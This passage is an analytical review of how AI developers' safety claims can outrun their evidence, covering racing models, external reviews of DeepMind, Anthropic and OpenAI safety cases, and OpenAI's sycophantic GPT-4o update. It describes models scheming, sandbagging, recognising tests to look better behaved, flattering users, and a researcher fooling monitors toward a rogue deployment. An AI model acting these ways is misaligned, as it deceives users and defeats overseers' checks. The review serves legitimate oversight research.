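In the testing example, a pass was informative because unsafe models passed less often than safe ones. If unsafe models also passed 95% of the time, a pass would leave the chance of danger at 20%, however much the test cost. Rae and Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. GS Yuasa, for example, scanned every battery for manufacturing defects but set the scanner's resolution too low to show them.

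Rae and Alexander drew their examples from official reports on four disasters: the 787 batteries, Deepwater Horizon, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and an Australian programme to insulate homes in which four people died. They listed the safety activities in each and set aside any that nobody had carried out, that nobody had expected to reveal danger, that had changed people's beliefs without changing their actions, or that had no bearing on the accident. They then sorted what remained by the way it had failed:

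- analysts missed the hazard or underrated it
- they found a problem but blamed the test
- managers examined bad news more strictly than good news, a tendency that psychologists have tested in experiments
- the analysts were uncertain, but their doubts dropped out of the summaries.

The process in the Australian case was simple. Officials held workshops and hired consultants to help prepare a list of risks. Early discussions covered training and workplace safety, but the final list left both out. The minister was told that there had been a "comprehensive risk assessment". The consultants later said that the department had supplied the knowledge of the risks, while the department said that it had hired the consultants as experts.

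Rae and Alexander suggest that such failures are likely when people already believe the system is safe, care more about complying with a standard than about finding danger, or count an assessment as successful when it finds nothing. Failures are also likely when senior staff want certainty, when the analysts lack the necessary skill or work apart from the designers, or when the organisation has no time or money to fix whatever they find. Several of these seven conditions could easily coincide at an AI company in the last week before a launch.

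Rae and Alexander studied only accidents, with the benefit of hindsight, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They present their causes as "cautious hypotheses" and propose studying ordinary projects to see how often safety work leads to a different design. Their requirement that the activity changed nobody's belief is also too broad on its own, because a good test of a safe system will usually confirm what people already thought. A better question is whether a bad result would have changed the decision. A model's failures in long-running tasks led OpenAI to suspend internal access to it, which counts against the theory in that instance.

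The sociologist Lee Clarke described a similar problem in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examines plans for disasters that no organisation knew how to handle, such as an enormous oil spill or the evacuation of cities before a nuclear attack. Because the planners lacked relevant experience, they compared the disaster to something familiar, such as evacuation before a hurricane. Clarke called the results *fantasy documents*. Their writers need not be lying, but the plans serve mainly to persuade other people that the organisation is in control. A safety case for a model with new abilities would resemble a fantasy document if it argued mainly that the previous model caused no trouble, instead of making specific predictions that somebody could test before release.

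Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors inspect an organisation's system of controls because they can seldom inspect everything it does. They check whether it has procedures, keeps records and obtains signatures. Organisations learn to produce these, and an audit can then become a ritual that reassures outsiders although nobody has looked closely at the work. An auditor of an AI company might confirm that a committee met and received two reports without reading any test logs. But good procedures do prevent some accidents, and an auditor who repeats a sample of the tests is examining the work directly. To tell a ritual from a substantive audit, one could ask whether the auditors have ever refused approval, and what they examined when they gave it.

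Some writers mostly blame the organisation, while two others focus more on the people doing the work. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that asking people to make the case for safety leads them to look for supporting evidence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how staff grow used to warning signs, which she calls the normalisation of deviance.

### Competition between developers

Unlike the theories so far, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) requires a rival. It models how much safety a team would give up to finish first when *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity,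 *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

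*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety. The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues was that information makes matters worse. When the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

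In this model, every team knows exactly how safe its own system is. Competition gives the teams a reason to accept more risk, but no team overstates how safe its system is. To explain endorsement beyond the evidence, the model would also have to assume that a team must convince somebody, perhaps a regulator, its own staff or itself, that the system is safe before the team can go ahead.

In later models, firms do not always race when a disaster would ruin all of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop permanently. When the risk is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, so they face a coordination problem. If each can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop. If they find out too slowly, they may both race until disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and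 Koh (2026) study firms that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. They find that firms race when risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous, reflects a difference between the models. In theirs, the teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let each firm watch its rival and react, so transparency can help in a way that it could not in a single choice.

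*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Because the loss is shared, it cancels out when a player compares moving now with waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, mainly over whether a firm's restraint would slow its rival. If it would not, the firm faces much the same danger whatever it does, and only the prize affects its choice. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and so may not serve the racer's own interests.

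Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative calculation with three companies to estimate how much restraint might reduce the chance of catastrophe. He assumes a 75% chance if the companies race, and finds that it falls to about 4% if they all adopt the same limit on the share of computing power spent on research. If only one company adopts the limit, the chance falls much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario, and he also works through a case that starts from 25%. His calculation addresses how fast companies develop AI, but not whether they describe the danger honestly.

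*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. The experiment paired about 340 people, who repeatedly chose between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one. Each unsafe step raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the main prediction, players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe step more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind. Those patterns still need a separate test, and no player had to claim that an unsafe step was safe.

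### Running out of time, and the cost of waiting

Some AI safety researchers expect that companies will be unable to finish high-assurance safety cases, which show that the chance of catastrophe is very small, before they build systems that need them. Suppose a company wants the chance below 0.25%, but after favourable tests its staff still see a 3% chance that the model is scheming, meaning that it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Gathering enough evidence to cut that 3% twelvefold might take years. A company that waited alone would lose its place at the frontier, so these researchers expect it to go ahead.

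The argument predicts missing safety cases more directly than false ones, because a company that has not pledged to pause could publish the 3% and proceed anyway. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies sometimes hold a model back, but a company gives up far less by stopping one release than by staying out of the competition for years.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks. In the testing example, a company that refused all 860 models that passed on the first attempt would withhold 760 safe ones. Patients and researchers might go without a useful tool, and software engineers without help in finding security flaws. A careful company that falls behind may also lose the chance to study the most capable systems, leaving less careful rivals to decide how they are used. A decision-maker should weigh these drawbacks when deciding whether to release a model, but not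 when estimating its risk.

### Putting a number on confidence

One remedy for overstatement is to record how sure people are. Barrett and colleagues tried this with *Assurance 2.0*, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first shows that the argument is logically sound. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and the developer assesses any doubts that remain. The people involved can also give each basic claim a probability and combine these into a figure for the whole case.

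The level of confidence in a claim differs from the risk stated in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty might be 95% confident in predicting a sunny day. Similarly, a developer might claim that the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack is below 1% and be 90% confident in that claim. A decision-maker needs both numbers. In car and aircraft engineering, published standards help determine how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI.

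The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement. In a *Delphi* panel, experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models so that outsiders could repeat the process and read all the reasoning. That makes the estimate easier to check, but repeating the process does not make the estimate accurate. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, as reviewers do when they copy one another. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain, and saw more value in how estimating them exposed weak points. They also recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company and giving executives a visual summary of confidence.

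The usual objection to numerical risk estimates is that people can hide a guess behind a precise number. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, NASA staff received a report that put the chance of no foam breaking away from one part of the fuel tank at 99%. Rae and Alexander recount that the calculation left out several known foam losses and treated flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later put the chance of foam loss at about 10%, rather than the 1% the report implied. Leaving numbers out can also mislead. The same investigators criticised NASA's safety reports for describing risks vaguely and giving no range of uncertainty.

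Giving a range makes it easier to see that an estimate depends on a guess. The 12% in the testing example depends on the assumption that an unsafe model passes half the time. If the true rate could be from 30% to 80%, the chance that the model is unsafe after one pass could be from 7% to 17%. A reviewer who sees that range can ask the team how it chose the pass rate for unsafe models.

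## Outside reviews of published safety claims

The theories explain how a company could come to overstate a safety conclusion. Since 2025, several outside groups have compared companies' published conclusions with the evidence presented for them to see whether this happens. These reviews can show that a published argument fails to support its conclusion, but they reveal less about how the company reached that conclusion, because most reviewers saw only what the company chose to publish.

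### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

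The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to invent. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would copy anyone else. The team then examined the scope of the claim, checked the logic, listed defeaters, worked out how the model might cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They also built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which Nancy Leveson recommends as a remedy for the confirmation bias of the people who write a safety case.

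DeepMind's argument has two premises. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans (*S*) and at least basic situational awareness (*A*), meaning an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. With *H* for "the model can cause severe harm", the argument runs:

*H* implies (*S* and *A*); not *S* or not *A*; therefore not *H*.

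The logic is valid, and it lets DeepMind avoid the harder task of proving that the model's aims are good. But DeepMind's tests address only the second premise. If a model could do severe harm without stealth, it could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with employees. It claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples". The safety case describes three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions, but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example, case study or data for the claim about employees. They found a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserted that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. DeepMind inferred that a model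 under similar oversight would need similar skill, which the reviewers called "an intuitive analogy".

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. In each case, someone with access to a powerful system made one bad change, and the usual controls didn't stop it.

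How much these examples prove depends on what counts as a severe harm, which the safety case does not define. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's failure passes that threshold but Knight Capital's does not, and under DeepMind's wording perhaps neither would count. A defender of the case could reject both examples on this ground, but would then have to say what harm the case rules out. Both incidents were also accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a single disastrous change, but not how often a deliberate saboteur would get one through.

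The conclusion in the diagram of DeepMind's argument is also stronger and broader than in other parts of the paper. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, while the diagram uses "could not". Much of the text concerns harm through scheming, but the diagram covers severe harm of any kind. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be deliberate, since DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The paper's broadest claim therefore depends on that assumption, which is its least supported premise.

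Two members of the team graded the test evidence by asking, for each claim, whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviours that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
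| Current models lack basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

These grades are the judgement of two people, who found the exercise more useful than its results. They declined to give numerical probabilities because the tests overlapped and the numbers would have been too subjective. Their reasons for the grades are easier to check. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range, and it was unclear whether the model in use would have tools or a long-term memory that the tested version lacked. DeepMind also did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome.

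DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successors released within four months, but specified no measurable sign that would invalidate it sooner. The reviewers considered this a fundamental weakness. Situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the company was working to increase some of the abilities whose absence kept the model safe.

The reviewers also found the argument clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project began, and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers had many of their doubts on first reading, a week after some of them began studying the method, so finding flaws of this kind need not take four person-months.

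It is unclear whether anyone at DeepMind relied on the case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it and states that an experimental version had not reached the company's alert threshold, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed a deployment decision or was research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it to demonstrate a method, the review shows that the argument is weak, but not that anyone approved a deployment based on it.

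### Scores without an explanation

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman read what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported about their models' biological and cyber abilities. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, he complained that companies usually reported test scores and then a conclusion, with little to connect them. DeepMind at least set out an argument that outsiders could challenge.

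OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, a test that OpenAI said was close to no longer being useful. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without explaining why or saying what result would have led it to decide otherwise. On cyberattacks, it argued that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises, although one of them, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the exercises.

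Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, for which it had not ruled out dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a model less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest safety, and he objected only that the company had not disclosed its thresholds.

He also suspected that companies had underestimated their models through poor elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Users can often make several attempts too, and keep the best answer.

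When other researchers repeated Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still did not think the model was dangerous. Meta had reached a true conclusion from tests that could not support it. But he chose this and his other examples because they were bad, and called them "cherry-picked", so they show that such errors occur, but not how often.

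Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of what outsiders need to know to interpret a chemical or biological test. Two of the three usually scored a test independently before all three settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report supplied some of the required information. But even the best-documented tests met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in DeepMind's, counting partial passes.

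All three reports failed the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have refuted the company's conclusion.

Some omissions changed how the results looked. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of them on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had answered a harder version of one of the six. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

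STREAM is also newer than the reports, and McCaslin helped to write it. The three companies were among the most open about these tests, so the comparison probably makes the industry as a whole look more open than it is.

### What missing reasons can prove

A company may have reasoning that it doesn't publish. DeepMind's staff could have compared Gemini with human experts and discussed the result at length before approving the release. Companies also have good reasons to withhold details of a bioweapons test, and Reed and colleagues gave credit where an outside party had vouched for the withheld material. Stein-Perlman accepted that some of the companies' odd choices might be justified for reasons they had not explained. Readers of a public report can't tell from a gap alone whether the company has a good private argument or never worked one out.

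How much an omission counts against a safety claim depends partly on what was left out. Publishing a sample question might help an attacker or let the question leak into a model's training data, but a statement such as "we would have changed our conclusion above 80%" reveals very little. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff are supposed to set such scores in advance, so the company may well have had them. If it did, publishing them would have been easy, and their absence counts somewhat against the conclusion. This is still weak evidence, because people leave useful, easily published details out of reports for many reasons, including haste. To learn more, someone would have to see what the company did not publish.

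### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company's team responded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with the two reviews, but not with every concern. It thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

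In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, drawing on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement concerned the alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour and might therefore have missed more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

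METR worried in particular that the model could tell when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its developer will record a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If a new version recognises 95%, the recorded rate falls to 0.5%, and the model looks four times better behaved although its conduct in ordinary use is the same. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, has raised this problem about Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI cites that work alongside its own findings on o3, and accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence of good conduct unless the developer also estimates how often the model recognised the test.

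The clearest finding of overstatement came in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

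The miscount favoured Anthropic, but it was probably a less serious problem than the small sample. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees all said that the model could not do their job. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all staff might still disagree. If one of the 20 had not answered, the figure would be 15%.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the February report inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Its agreement depended on later evidence, which can support the conclusion but does not make the report's argument adequate. That evidence included METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

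This review also helps to test whether the companies simply keep their best reasoning private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence it considered, including Anthropic's answers to its earlier questions, a draft internal review, and five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version of the sabotage report. The reviewer had read all this and still judged the published case inadequate. Anthropic may have held other evidence that METR never saw, but secrecy is a less convincing explanation here than for reports that nobody outside has checked.

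In its next assessment, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and sounded less sure about automated research because its best tests had become too easy. It also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. If nobody at Anthropic knew of the gap, its earlier conclusions about chemical and biological misuse were honest errors on this point. The revision shows that a company can lower its stated confidence while still selling its models.

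Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's decision to estimate both the total risk and the risk it adds to everyone else's. But he thought the company conceded versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. METR published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in October and November.

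### A review across four companies

In these reviews, METR responded to arguments that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, presents its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

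METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

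The evidence on monitoring was mixed. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR thought the strongest models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because they had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Either finding alone would mislead readers, and a company could call its monitors sound by quoting only the one about written reasoning.

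None of the companies had the right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements. They did have other kinds of influence, and METR was frank about them:

- any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its private information
- companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions
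- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment
- it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

The result is hard to generalise because companies could withdraw without readers being told. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing a bad draft, or if METR had dropped a finding it judged marginal. METR stands by its conclusions, and it had less reason to soften them than the details, because it had promised to flag any redaction that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one common pressure on auditors. However, companies do supply access and free use of their models, and METR could not repeat the exercise if they stopped.

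### Assessors inside OpenAI

After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September 2026 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessment as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. The four organisations were also supposed to find failures that OpenAI had not anticipated.

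According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers the four firms "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems, and conversations with staff. Zvi, drawing on their announcements, found that the terms vary a good deal between the four.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
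|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
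| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

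Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dropped a known doubt from a safety case the night before sign-off. Under these rules, Apollo could look for the earlier draft and publish if it found one. Without the draft or OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. This keeps rumours out of the public report, but it also makes real omissions harder to report when they leave little written evidence.

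Assessors will have less opportunity to talk with staff than the word "embedded" suggests. *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, the Russian outlet Pravda.ru's account of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, says that assessors may have substantive discussions with a list of employees but must involve OpenAI's management to speak to anyone else. They also have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, where staff might voice doubts that never reach a formal document.

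Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve both the members of the assessment teams and the staff they interview. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but some of its evidence comes from OpenAI. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

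Korbak, Wang and Balesni, former safety researchers at OpenAI, regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. After that investigation, METR (2026) edited the emphasis and tone of its account in response to OpenAI's comments. Korbak complained that the new arrangement treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised. All three have a grievance because OpenAI dismissed them, but they also knew how the company dealt with outside assessors.

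An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by NPR replied that the industry has no established standard for embedded evaluations. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that several AI companies signed in September and that asks for independent assessment of safety controls. Zvi finds that claim plausible. He also welcomes the agreements as useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to do.

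Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. An employee can question a colleague without involving management, and can read the company's messages. Altman set this standard himself when he made the pledge, although a lack of industry standards might explain a cautious start. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still honour the pledge later.

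Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessments may establish whether a safety claim is true without revealing how executives came to approve it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

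## Companies' own accounts of their release and testing decisions

Outside assessors have so far seen little of how companies reach their decisions, so the fullest accounts of particular decisions come from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote its accounts of the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face incident after the public knew something had gone wrong. By then it knew which early signs had mattered, and it had a reason to make its errors look understandable. Anthropic publishes its system cards, which are reports on its models, when it releases each model, so hindsight cannot distort them, but the company has a model to sell. In both kinds of document, admissions that embarrass the company are more credible than explanations that excuse it.

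### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the update had passed. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm a malicious user might do. Finally, a small number of customers tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up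 ratings and how much people use each one.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and customers liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet produced a test that a new version had to pass. The company considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks, and decided to launch it. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and does not say who made the decision.

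The customers' approval was weak evidence on this point, because OpenAI had also used customers' approval to train the update, through a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether it is being useful or flattering users.

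Some invented numbers illustrate how little the A/B test could reveal about sycophancy. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that customers favour 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. A favourable test then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Their unease alone raises the chance from 10% to 25%. On these assumptions, the testers' vague remark is much stronger evidence of the danger than the precise A/B result, because the A/B test measured customers' preferences rather than sycophancy.

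The evidence supported the claim that customers liked the update. The launch also depended on a broader claim, which nobody seems to have written down, that the update was suitable for everyone who used ChatGPT, including people in distress. OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call" and thinks the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other checks. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about versions that then caused no problems. If this happened often, discounting the testers' unease was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

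Staff had recognised the problem by the Sunday after the launch. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even where it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, to let volunteers try them first. These changes closely matched what had gone wrong in April, when testers had no formal power to stop the release over the model's behaviour and the company's framework for severe risks did not cover sycophancy.

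### Staff surveys and the AI research threshold

Anthropic's policy has long included a capability threshold for AI research. Under the version that applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to meet a security standard, which it already did, and argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

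For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on automated tests. A model that failed at small research tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic treated a low score as enough to rule out the threshold and a high score only as a reason to look more closely. This approach stopped working with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 cutoff, and solved 21 of 45 hard software problems, just short of the limit of half. Anthropic therefore also asked its staff about the model, and it did the same for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

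| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
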